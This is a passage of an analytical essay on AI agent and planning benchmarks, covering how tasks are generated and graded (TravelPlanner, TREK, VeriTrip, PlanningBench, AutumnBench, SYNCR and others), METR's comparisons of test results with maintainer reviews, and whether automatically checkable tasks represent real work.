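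*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest to replacing TravelPlanner's students with a script. The seeded script fills templates from an invented database of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars. It prices a reference plan with the same cost rules as the grader, then sets the budget above that cost or, for some deliberately impossible tasks, below the lowest achievable cost. Of the 800 tasks, 533 have a solution. The other 267 are impossible because of the budget, a missing flight or a place that does not exist, and the agent must name the right reason.

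Every TREK reference answer scores full marks, but the grader might still reject other good plans. Qi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that any shortfall reflects the agent and not a strict grader.

A program can prove that a task has a solution only if it has a complete formal description of the task, which some benchmarks lack by design. In *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), agents plan from a fixed collection of 8,210 web documents and 4,146 images, with outdated and conflicting claims left in. People had to confirm that each of the 228 requests has a solution in this material. Xu and colleagues then ran an agent on every request and removed those that seemed unsolvable. This filter may also have removed some requests that were solvable but too hard for GPT-4.5, the model behind the agent.

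*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses people at a different stage. Twenty annotators with planning experience, together with researchers, reviewed real planning problems and sorted them into more than 30 types, such as hiring plans and power dispatch, then sorted each type's constraints into basic, medium and hard. A language model draws a type and some constraints, then writes a problem and a checklist. Another model attempts the problem, and a judge model grades the attempt.

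If the attempt passes every check, the pipeline makes basic constraints less likely and medium and hard ones more likely, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, multiplying the basic share by 0.6 and the other two by 1.6 would turn a mix of 60% basic, 30% medium and 10% hard into 36%, 48% and 16%.

Nothing in this loop proves that a problem has a solution, so a failed attempt can mean either that the generator wrote contradictory constraints or that the problem is hard. The safeguard is a human audit, which found that 86.15% of the sampled problems needed at most minor revision and the rest needed more substantial correction.

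### How much of the grading is code?

An automatic score can still depend on how a model reads the plan. PlanBench comes closest to scoring with code alone. It requires each action to be on its own line so that simple templates can parse it, and it marks a plan wrong if the parser cannot extract it. TREK needs no parsing because agents submit their plans through a tool.

In TravelPlanner and the travel half of DeepPlanning, a language model extracts the details of the plan before the rules are applied, so a parsing mistake can cause a good plan to fail. The plans themselves can also be malformed, as 12% to 18% of the outputs were when Jeong and colleagues reran three simpler agents on TravelPlanner.

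VeriTrip's grader compares each detail of a plan, such as a departure time or hotel name, with a hidden table of facts. A language model extracted the facts from the web documents and people checked every entry. The grader requires an exact match for numbers and times but only a close match for names, so its verdict on a misspelled hotel depends on how close is close enough. It measures the route by the excess distance per stop,

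max(0, *D* − *D*ₘᵢₙ) / *n*

where *D* is the distance in the agent's plan, *D*ₘᵢₙ is a solver's shortest route through the same places, and *n* is the number of places. The solver sees only coordinates, so an agent that takes a detour because a museum opens late gets a worse score.

Graders also apply budget limits differently. In VeriTrip's published example, a $2,000 budget allows spending up to $3,000. TREK's budget score falls exponentially with any overspend, to 0.37 for a plan 25% over budget, and a plan counts as perfect only if it gets full marks on every measure. Both rules are deterministic, but "within budget" would mean different things on the two benchmarks.

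PlanningBench relies most on a model for grading. GPT-oss-120b reads each plan and decides whether it satisfies each checklist item. This lets the benchmark cover many kinds of planning without a separate program for each, but the grading is not deterministic. GPT-5.4, the best model tested, satisfied 92.35% of checklist items at its highest reasoning setting but satisfied all of them on only 63.17% of the 467 problems.

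### Making harder tests

Researchers can raise a test's difficulty more easily when a program supplies the solutions. In the original PlanBench results, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems (34.3%). Those problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) considered them too easy for recent models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, they generated 360 new problems in eight domains from a planning competition, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps.

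GPT-3.5 solved none of the new problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best specialised planner solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The planners used far less computing power, often solving a problem within seconds on a single processor core. Still, the result overturns the earlier conclusion that language models cannot reliably solve even simple planning problems.

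Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell only to 231, although DeepSeek-R1's fell from 157 to 93. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. On the four it never identified, it solved 134 problems, compared with 141 under the original names, so recalling a familiar domain cannot explain most of its success.

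To extend TravelPlanner in the same way, someone would have to write more plans, and plans for longer trips would probably take more than 12 minutes each.

Formal problems also make it possible to test separate parts of planning. *ACPBench* (2024) generates questions about single steps, such as whether an action is possible in a given state, with wording templates written by five researchers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used its harder successor, which has eight types of task with 130 questions each. They asked whether one underlying ability could explain the results of 11 open models. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two abilities, in which the chance of a correct answer is

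*p* = *σ*(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × *σ*(*θ*₂ − *b*₂)

Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the model's abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and *σ* turns a difference into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in the other.

The ability to judge which actions are possible now and what they would change improved with larger models and with written reasoning. The ability to judge what can ever be reached and what every successful plan must pass through barely improved. Huang and colleagues tested only models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest models. A version with four abilities also predicted unseen answers slightly better than the version with two, so the choice of two partly reflects a preference for simplicity. Even so, the study suggests that a single planning score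 can hide a weakness. TravelPlanner's breakdown by constraint shows which rule a plan broke, but not which of these abilities was missing.

### The benchmarks side by side

| Benchmark | Who words the request | What shows that a solution exists | What grades the plan | Human work | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | GPT-4, from random values | A graduate student's plan | A script, after a model parses the plan | 245 hours and $980 for the plans, plus the team's review | Taste, and unstated needs beyond eight fixed rules |
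| PlanBench | Templates | A planner's solution | A plan validator | One-off work for each domain | Everything outside a small formal world |
| TOP | Human templates that a model rephrases | A list of all possible itineraries | Comparison with the computed optimum | A template and procedure for each question type | Any trade-off between time and other goals |
| DeepPlanning | A model, with expert revision | A database adjusted to leave one best solution, plus an expert check | Code, after a model parses travel plans | Expert review of the tasks | Taste that the request does not state |
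| TREK | Templates | A program's reference plan | Code | 15 reviewers, who rated the reference plans | Needs missing from its table of traveller types |
| VeriTrip | A model, from real travel guides | Human review | Code, with close matching for names | Checks of every extracted fact and every request | Live prices, sold-out tickets and booking |
| PlanningBench | A model | No formal proof; a human audit | A model judge with a checklist | 20 annotators, who built the categories and audited problems | Anything missing from the checklist |

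### Taste and unstated needs

TravelPlanner's commonsense constraints are meant to capture preferences that travellers leave unstated. But a plan that returned to a traveller's favourite café every morning would break the rule against repeating restaurants. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently and that the rules reflect their own consensus.

TREK takes the idea further with 13 traveller types, including people with children, elderly travellers and luxury travellers. A table lists the facilities each type needs. The request mentions the type but not the facilities, and code checks whether the bookings provide them. This check was the hardest part of the benchmark. GPT-5.6, the best of 15 models, failed it on 53.7% of the tasks where it applied, compared with 13.3% for its next weakest measure. GPT-5.6 produced a perfect plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks,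 and the median model did so for 6.6%. Claude models were not tested because they were unavailable where Qi and colleagues ran the comparison.

An agent fails here when it does not book a facility on the designers' list, though it may still have met the traveller's needs. Qi and colleagues once listed 19 pairs of traveller types as incompatible, then dropped the list after finding that several pairs reflected stereotypes about age or disability. The table of needs is also a set of human opinions, which can be wrong even when applied deterministically.

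TravelBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, uses real requests and preferences from users of a Chinese map service. In its conversational tasks, a simulated user knows the preferences, and the agent has to ask for them. Cheng, Hu and colleagues considered rule-based scoring unreliable for such varied tasks, so they used a model judge that rates qualities such as planning and clarity from 1 to 5. Code grades only the 100 requests that the agent should decline, so using real preferences meant giving up deterministic grading for the rest of the benchmark.

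### What human annotation adds

A solver could probably have proved, without human help, that TravelPlanner's requests had solutions, because its database is closed and its rules are explicit. A longer search could also have shown how much slack the budgets left. VeriTrip needed people because its facts are scattered across web pages that contradict one another.

Avoiding hand annotation would have saved little money. An attempt in the agent tests described earlier cost $1.84 on average. At that price, running one model once on TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests would cost $1,840, almost twice the $980 the students earned. That figure leaves out the team's own review, but a generator also has to be designed and checked.

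As with generated mathematics problems, people seem most useful for checking that a task's wording matches its rules. These checks seem to matter, since about one in seven problems in PlanningBench's audit needed substantial correction.

The benefits of writing whole tasks by hand are less clear. Zhao and colleagues trained copies of one model on sets of about 300 planning problems each. On average, the model fully solved 28.85% of TravelPlanner requests before training, 33.86% after training on problems that annotators wrote from scratch, and 46.86% after training on PlanningBench's generated problems.

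The advantage does not seem to come from generation itself. Another generated set, with less emphasis on problems that have a definite best answer, raised the average score on three general tests of following instructions by only 0.75 points, compared with 3.07 for the human-written set and 7.06 for the main generated set. Definite answers may matter more than who writes the problems, though Zhao and colleagues say more systematic experiments are needed. The experiment also used the sets for training, so it does not show that they would make good tests.

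TREK's reviewers rated reference plans for realism, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5. TravelPlanner's 245 hours might have been better spent on similar reviews of finished plans, because a script can already check whether a plan obeys the rules but can't judge whether anyone would want to take the trip.

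## Are tasks that a program can check typical of the work people want done?

If designers regularly leave out whatever a script can't check, such as whether a traveller would enjoy a trip, benchmark scores may measure performance on an unusual sample of work.

Some kinds of work never become benchmark items because nobody can write down what separates a good result from a bad one. Other work does become a benchmark item, but the designer keeps only the qualities that a program can check.

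A benchmark could miss parts of organising a meeting in two ways. Finding a common hour makes a good test item, but persuading a colleague to give up lunch does not, because the outcome depends on the colleague. An agent that books the right hour but sends a rude invitation would also pass a check of the time. Hua and colleagues list coordination among 18 activities that recur across office and professional jobs. They define it as aligning people, constraints and timing around shared work, and name scheduling and task routing as its usual proxies in benchmarks.

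### A generator with instructions to avoid open questions

This selection is usually hard to see because designers rarely publish the tasks they decided against. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a view of it because a language model designs the tasks and the paper publishes the model's instructions. The system generates data-analysis tasks in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging for agents to solve.

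The model starts with a concept made up of a scientific field, a type of data and what a solver must work out. It then plans and builds the question, the data files and the answer. An agent attempts each task three times, and a judge model decides whether the question has a unique answer and how reliably the agent found it. If the task is ambiguous or too easy, the model revises it, for up to 10 rounds in all.

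At the concept stage, Kim and colleagues instruct the model to avoid concepts whose answers would naturally need a range, a tolerance, a subjective interpretation or an arbitrary choice of settings, "unless the future data can force one exact choice". The instructions for building the task are stricter, allowing only exact-match grading and requiring every answer to be a single string. If a concept keeps producing ambiguous questions, the model has to move it towards a question with one possible answer, so the system also filters out open questions during revision.

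These instructions make sense for anyone who wants reproducible grades. But scientists constantly have to decide things like whether a noisy result justifies another experiment, and such questions seem unlikely to satisfy the rule.

The clinical imaging tasks show how requiring a checkable answer can remove some of the interpretation from a question. Kim and colleagues started from a human-made benchmark in which a language model grades answers to open-ended questions, and made versions that each have one exact string as the answer. One version supplies a chest X-ray and a file of coordinates for points along the heart and chest. The solver must use only the coordinates to compute the cardiothoracic ratio, which compares the width of the heart with the width of the chest. The answer is 0.540, and an agent can find it without looking at the X-ray. Two radiologists might differ slightly on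 where the edge of the heart lies, but the coordinates already specify it. Other items keep more of the interpretation, including one that requires the solver to classify patterns in heart scans, with four permitted answers.

Kim and colleagues also had two models rate, from 1 to 5, how useful the tasks would be in real research. The generated clinical tasks scored 3.59 or 3.96, depending on which model wrote them, and the human-made originals scored 2.59. But the same two models had written the generated tasks, and no scientists took part in the rating. The ratings also cover only the tasks that the system kept, so they cannot show which kinds of question are missing.

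### Which occupations the benchmarks cover

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, looked for kinds of work missing from agent benchmarks as a whole. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and used GPT-5 to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to the fields of work and skills in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

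The benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing, mostly programming, although computing accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, so agents could in principle attempt much of it. Yet management accounts for only 1.4% of the matched examples and law for 0.3%. Most examples involve getting information or working with computers, and few involve dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job.

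A benchmark with more tasks does not necessarily cover more kinds of work:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Fields of work covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBench | 20,020 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| WorkArena | 16,833 | 26.1% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| TravelPlanner | 1,000 | 8.7% | 44.4% |
| GAIA | 466 | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| GDPval | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | 30.4% | 56.1% |

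WorkArena tests agents in office software, and its 16,833 tasks cover 6 of O*NET's 23 job families (26.1%). GDPval's 220 public tasks, which experts wrote, cover 11 (47.8%). When Wang and colleagues sampled requests from TravelPlanner, new ones typically stopped adding job families or skills after about eight.

Coverage is a crude measure because one task is enough to count a whole job family as covered. WorkArena and GDPval also differ in coverage partly because they had different purposes. GDPval was built around 44 occupations chosen in advance, whereas WorkArena was built to test one kind of software. The figures show that a large number of tasks does not guarantee breadth, but they do not show that automatic grading or generation prevents it. ColBench, a synthesised set, covers 10 job families, more than the hand-made TheAgentCompany. Wang and colleagues criticise ColBench's tasks for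 capturing only simplified fragments of real work.

The study also covers only agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the neglected fields already have plenty of simpler tests, in which a model answers a question in one step. Counting those might have made the gap in a field like law look smaller.

### Does ease of checking explain the gap?

Wang and colleagues conclude that designers choose tasks less for their economic importance than for "methodological convenience", and favour fields where results are easy to verify. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern of tasks chosen, without measuring how easy the work in each field is to check. Other causes could produce the same pattern. Computer scientists build most of these benchmarks, and they know programming better than law. GitHub holds huge numbers of public bug reports along with the code that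 fixed them, while law firms and managers keep their files confidential. AI companies also make a lot of money from coding tools. These causes are hard to separate from checkability, because programmers write tests as part of their ordinary work, which makes code both easy to obtain and easy to check.

GAIA does not fit the explanation well. Its questions have short factual answers that code can match, yet it covers as many job families as GDPval, which relies on expert graders, but less than half as many skills. Perhaps requiring a checkable answer still allows questions about almost any subject but narrows what the solver has to do, though this is only a guess from two benchmarks.

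del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-Building Benchmarks*, came closer to measuring how much work is testable. They started with 2,058 core duties from occupations in business and finance, computing, and management. Their aim was an exam that a language model writes, another model takes using only text, and a script scores. After they filtered the duties using Claude 3.7 Sonnet's assessment of what each exam would need, only 149 (7.2%) qualified.

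This figure is a weaker measure of checkability than it seems, because the main obstacle was the need for tools such as a spreadsheet or a web browser. Only 225 duties needed none. Computing had the smallest share of suitable duties, at 3.9%, compared with 9.8% for business and finance. Agent benchmarks show the reverse pattern, probably because programmers need to run code, which the exam did not allow. The share of work that can be tested therefore depends partly on which tools the test-taker has.

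The exams also show how a duty changes when a script has to score it. One duty of company treasurers is to evaluate the accounting staff and to recommend and carry out promotions and dismissals. On the exam for this duty, models read written materials and filled in a structured answer, which a Python script compared with a key. They averaged 79.9%. A real treasurer would also have to talk to the people involved, which the exam could not test.

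### What passing the tests leaves out

Even when a task comes from real work, the check may cover only part of the result. Hua and colleagues give the example of OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about old US Treasury bulletins. In one item, the agent has to find monthly defence spending for 1940 and 1953, adjust it for inflation and round the result. The grader checks only the final number, though an employer would probably also want the sources and the calculation so that a colleague could review them.

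Software is a good field for measuring how much automated checks miss, because open-source maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, can review work that has already passed the tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared maintainers' judgements with test results.

In August 2025, METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found that none was ready to merge into the project without changes.

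The figure of none in 15 is less informative than it sounds, because 11 of the attempts had already failed the tests. Only the other four show what the tests missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or type errors. One did not implement the core of the task correctly, although it had passed every test. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took, but describes these estimates as very rough.

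In March 2026, METR published a larger follow-up study that used real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model whose work maintainers would accept on 34% of the problems, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, compared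 with 35 points lower without the adjustment.

Maintainers rejected some changes for style, but rejected others because they broke something else or did not fix the reported problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted any change that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The scores were still roughly half the test scores. The tests rarely seemed to fail good work. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem.

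METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompting might have fixed many of the problems. The study covered three of the benchmark's 12 projects and a single agent set-up, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing over time, but most of the growth disappeared when it counted only models that were the best when released. It also notes that the projects in the August study have unusually strict standards, so agents might do better elsewhere.

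I think the studies show the limits of these particular tests more clearly than the limits of automatic checking. Standard tools can detect formatting and type errors, and many projects run them on every change. A broader set of tests could catch some of the changes that break other code. Adding these checks to a benchmark would bring its scores closer to the maintainers' verdicts. Other objections, such as that the code is needlessly long or will be hard to maintain, are harder to turn into rules.

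### When the checkable part is 30% of the job

METR suggests that models might be better at checkable tasks than at other work if developers train them mostly with automatic rewards. A benchmark of checkable tasks would then test models on the kind of task they were trained on most.

Suppose an office assistant has 100 tasks a week. A program can check 30 of them, such as booking meetings and updating records, while the other 70, such as replying to an unhappy client, need human judgement. A benchmark that relies on automatic checking would cover only the 30.

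| | Checkable tasks done well (of 30) | Other tasks done well (of 70) | Benchmark score | Share of the whole job done well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 27 | 28 | 90% | 55% |
| Agent B | 24 | 42 | 80% | 66% |

Agent A scores higher on the benchmark, but agent B does more of the job. A's 90% score alone shows only that A does between 27 and 97 of the 100 tasks well. Gains in the score can also overstate progress. If an earlier version of A did 18 of the checkable tasks and the same 28 others well, A's benchmark score has since risen by 30 points, but its share of the job has risen by only 9 points.

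The error depends on how differently the agent performs on tasks a program can check and tasks it can't. If A were equally good at both, the benchmark would give the right answer despite covering less than a third of the job. Testers can estimate the difference only by having people grade some of the other 70.

### Hand-made tasks are selective too

Benchmarks that people write and grade are not a random sample of work either. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, reviews three of them: GDPval; the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real projects by freelancers on Upwork; and APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

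The Remote Labor Index uses human graders, so it can include only projects whose results they can judge by looking or listening. The set therefore leans towards animation, product design and other multimedia work. Brand and Burnham point out that remote work covers far more than this.

APEX-Agents has the opposite emphasis. Experts wrote its tasks and tested them on leading models along the way to make them harder. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from normal work. According to *APEX-Agents* (2026), 422 of the 480 tasks require only a typed message as the answer. One sample task, chosen for its brevity, is to report a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. A generator could easily have produced that question, but the setting is more realistic because the agent has to find the information in a simulated office with an average of 166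 files, many of them irrelevant.

In all three benchmarks, the agent receives one set of instructions and submits one result. It can't ask the client what they meant or revise its work after comments. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply all the information the task needs. Relying on judgement rather than measurement, Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they argue that even very high scores would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. They think workers would delegate more isolated tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking.

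The Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, also provides some evidence against the worry that models improve only where a program can grade them. In February 2026, the best score was 4%, and Brand and Burnham thought this benchmark would probably take the longest of the three to saturate. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of that large rise may come from better tools for the agents, because Brand and Burnham thought the set-ups then in use suited the work poorly. Photoshop, for example, would not run on the agents' Linux desktop.

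Checkable tasks may not be typical of the work people want done, but hand-made benchmarks are not a neutral standard to compare them with, because nearly every grading method favours some kinds of work. A set of tasks that depends on human graders may be narrower in some respects than one that depends on code.

### Grading more of the work

Some newer benchmarks try to cover more of what professionals do while keeping results verifiable. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), built with help from more than 250 industry experts, covers fields missing from other benchmarks. The paper notes that high benchmark scores have not led to economically meaningful use of AI in many professions, and attributes this largely to the benchmarks. The new benchmark's tasks are long pieces of professional work with outcomes that a grader can verify. They span non-physical industries, defined with the help of the US government's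 classification of occupations.

According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page, the collection has more than 1,500 tasks, 147 of them public, in 55 industries, and the project aims for 5,000 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the page's leaderboard with a pass rate of 38.2% and a score of 63.2%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 34.2% and 59.3%. The scores are higher than the pass rates, presumably because agents get partial credit for tasks they did not finish correctly.

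This design should reduce the bias towards programming. It does less to capture the qualities left out within a task, because every task still needs a verifiable outcome. An expert who contributes a task from law or management has to choose a part of the work that produces such an outcome.

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, is limited to software but grades more of each change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the central question is whether a maintainer would merge the agent's work. The benchmark combines tests with written criteria and other checks to grade correctness, the quality of the agent's own tests, style, adherence to the project's conventions, and whether the agent changed more than it needed to. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page adds that maintainers write the criteria and that the agent does not see the tests. These criteria cover many of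 the faults that METR found in work that had passed its tests.

FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026, also grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. The following month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison.

Broader grading brings back some of the problems that automatic checks were supposed to remove. Someone who knows the project has to write criteria for each task, and those criteria cover only the objections that person anticipated. Judging whether code follows a project's conventions may also require a person or a model, which makes the grading non-deterministic. The maintainers in METR's study approved only 68% of the human changes that their own projects had already merged, so even very good criteria may not match a particular maintainer's decision.

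## Do scores on generated tasks predict results elsewhere?

A benchmark that covers only a small part of a job can still be useful if the models that do best on that part also do best on the rest. In the invented example of the office assistants, they did not. To test this with real models, researchers can score the same models on the generated benchmark and on an outside criterion, such as questions about real footage or work that people grade, and compare the two rankings.

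### Comparing two rankings

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds whose rules people wrote as short programs. An agent first explores a world with no goal, then has to fill in a hidden part of the grid, notice when a rule changes, or reach a target pattern. Code grades all three tests. Warrier and colleagues compared six models' scores with results on public leaderboards, two of which appear here.

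| Model | AutumnBench | SWE-bench Verified | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% (1st) | 75.6% (1st) | 94.2% (1st) |
| o3 | 27.5% (2nd) | 58.4% (3rd) | 88.3% (3rd) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% (3rd) | 74.6% (2nd) | 74.3% (5th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% (4th) | 35.0% (5th) | 73.3% (6th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% (5th) | 53.6% (4th) | 87.7% (4th) |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% (6th) | 30.2% (6th) | 91.0% (2nd) |

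Spearman's rank correlation, written *ρ*, measures how well two rankings agree. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then without ties

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Spearman's *ρ* is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Between AutumnBench and SWE-bench Verified, four models move by one place and two keep the same rank, so the squared rank differences (Σ*d*²) sum to 4 and *ρ* = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Between AutumnBench and AIME, Qwen3 moves four places, which contributes 16 of the total of 26, and *ρ* falls to 0.26.

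Warrier and colleagues expected this pattern because a coding agent, unlike a contestant in a maths exam, has to learn how a piece of software behaves by acting on it. But the comparison covers only six models. Of the 720 ways to order them, 12 would agree with the SWE-bench ranking at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a match about once in 60 tries. Warrier and colleagues also calculated 16 correlations, from four AutumnBench scores and four outside tests, which made a chance match more likely. One of the 16 is a perfect 1.00, but it is based on only three models.

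The same table includes GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with no connection to grid worlds. GPQA Diamond and AutumnBench each have a 0.90 correlation with SWE-bench Verified across the five models that have scores on all three tests. On this evidence, AutumnBench does not yet predict coding results any better than an existing test.

AutumnBench's ranking is also rather unstable. Each model made one attempt per problem. When Warrier and colleagues tried four prompts on eight of the worlds, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt and 6% with a version that another tool had polished, falling from first to last of the three models tested. SWE-bench Verified is also automatically graded, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed it. Even a strong correlation with its scores would therefore be limited evidence of performance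 on real work.

### Synthetic videos and real footage

*SYNCR* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can combine information from several videos. Its 4,000 multiple-choice questions use three simulators, and a program reads each answer from the simulator's records. In one task, the model must find the object that reached the highest speed across two clips. The simulator stores every object's speed, while an annotator could only estimate it by eye. Four graduate students, voting together, got 68% on that task.

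Ghazanfari and colleagues compared SYNCR scores with results on two parts of MVU-Eval, a benchmark of real footage annotated by people. They ran 17 open-weight models on both benchmarks with the same test software, which is more careful than borrowing leaderboard scores. The rank correlation between SYNCR scores and MVU-Eval scores was 0.86 for temporal reasoning questions and 0.92 for comparison questions.

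Large models tend to be better at everything, so some of this agreement may only reflect size. A partial correlation removes the share that a third variable explains:

*ρ*ₓᵧ.𝓏 = (*ρ*ₓᵧ − *ρ*ₓ𝓏*ρ*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *ρ*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *ρ*ᵧ𝓏²))

Here *x* is the SYNCR score, *y* is the score on real footage and *z* is the number of parameters. Parameter count correlates at about 0.60 with the SYNCR score and 0.58 with the score on real temporal reasoning, so the partial correlation between the two scores is (0.855 − 0.60 × 0.58) / √(0.64 × 0.66), or 0.78. For the comparison questions it is 0.87.

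Model size is a poor measure of ability, though. LLaVA-OneVision 72B, one of the two largest models in the set, scored 25.2% on SYNCR, about what guessing would give. Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge that general skill at understanding video could produce the whole correlation, even if SYNCR doesn't specifically measure how well models combine videos.

The correlation also depends on which models are included. The four weakest models on SYNCR all scored about as well as guessing, and they were also the four weakest on both kinds of real question. They are easy to tell apart from the rest, which raises the correlation a lot. But someone choosing a model usually has to choose between good ones, and among the eight best models on SYNCR, the correlations in the published scores drop to 0.37 for temporal reasoning and 0.48 for comparison. InternVL3.5 38B came second on SYNCR but tied for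 eighth of 17 on real temporal reasoning with a 7-billion-parameter model. Eight models are too few for a precise figure, but 0.86 seems to overstate how much SYNCR would help someone choose between good models.

### Do toy games reveal real visual reasoning?

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) address this question directly in *Game2Real-Bench*. They divide visual reasoning into fine-grained perception, spatial reasoning, constraint reasoning and sequential planning. They wrote generators for 18 small visual puzzle games across these four capabilities, such as counting stacked blocks when some are hidden or following a cube as it rolls. A solver or verifier for each game checks the answers. The team also collected 400 real-world questions, about 100 for each capability, mostly from existing benchmarks and datasets, and matched games to these questions by the reasoning involved, not by appearance.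 In one real-world task, built from furniture assembly videos, the model has to recognise how an item looks before and after a step.

Across 25 models, overall scores on 1,000 game items had a rank correlation of 0.935 with overall scores on the real questions. Of the studies here, this one gives the strongest evidence that generated tasks can rank models much as natural ones do, because it covers the most models and deliberately pairs the two kinds of task.

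The pairing should allow a sharper test, because if the perception games measured perception in particular, they would predict real perception better than the planning games do. The correlations below come from ranking the 25 models on each capability's published scores.

| | Real perception | Real spatial | Real constraint | Real planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception games | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
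| Spatial games | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Constraint games | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Planning games | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The four matched pairs average 0.82 and the twelve mismatched pairs average 0.79. The constraint games are the best predictor of real perception. With about 100 real questions per capability, noise could hide a modest difference, but the simplest interpretation is that each set of games mostly measures a model's general visual ability. The scores are therefore good enough for a rough ranking, but a low score on one game is little evidence of a particular weakness.

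A high correlation is also weak evidence of how large the gaps between models are. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Qwen3.8-27B 81.4% to 61.0% on the planning games, but Qwen led 72% to 68% on the real planning questions.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether games help models with real tasks. They gave four models one randomly chosen solved game example before each real question. Constraint reasoning improved by 4.9 points on average, mostly because one model rose from 24% to 40%. Perception got worse for all four models, falling by 4.9 points on average, and the overall average fell by 1.3 points. This is a weak test of transfer, because an example from an unrelated game may distract a model that needs to look closely at a picture. Training on the games would be a stronger test, which Liu and colleagues leave to later work.

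### A competition in which everyone used the same model

The models discussed so far range from tiny to very large. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between systems that were much more alike. The entries were agents that monitor and maintain industrial equipment such as chillers, and all of them ran on the same language model, Llama 3 70B. Teams could change the prompts in the planning track and the code that carries out a plan in the execution track. The organisers took each team's best entry on 11 public scenarios and ran it on 11 hidden ones about other types of equipment.

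The contest had 149 registered teams, but the comparison covers only 20 planning entries and 13 execution entries. The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for execution. The team with the highest public execution score fell from 72.73% to a hidden score of 45.45%, while two other teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%.

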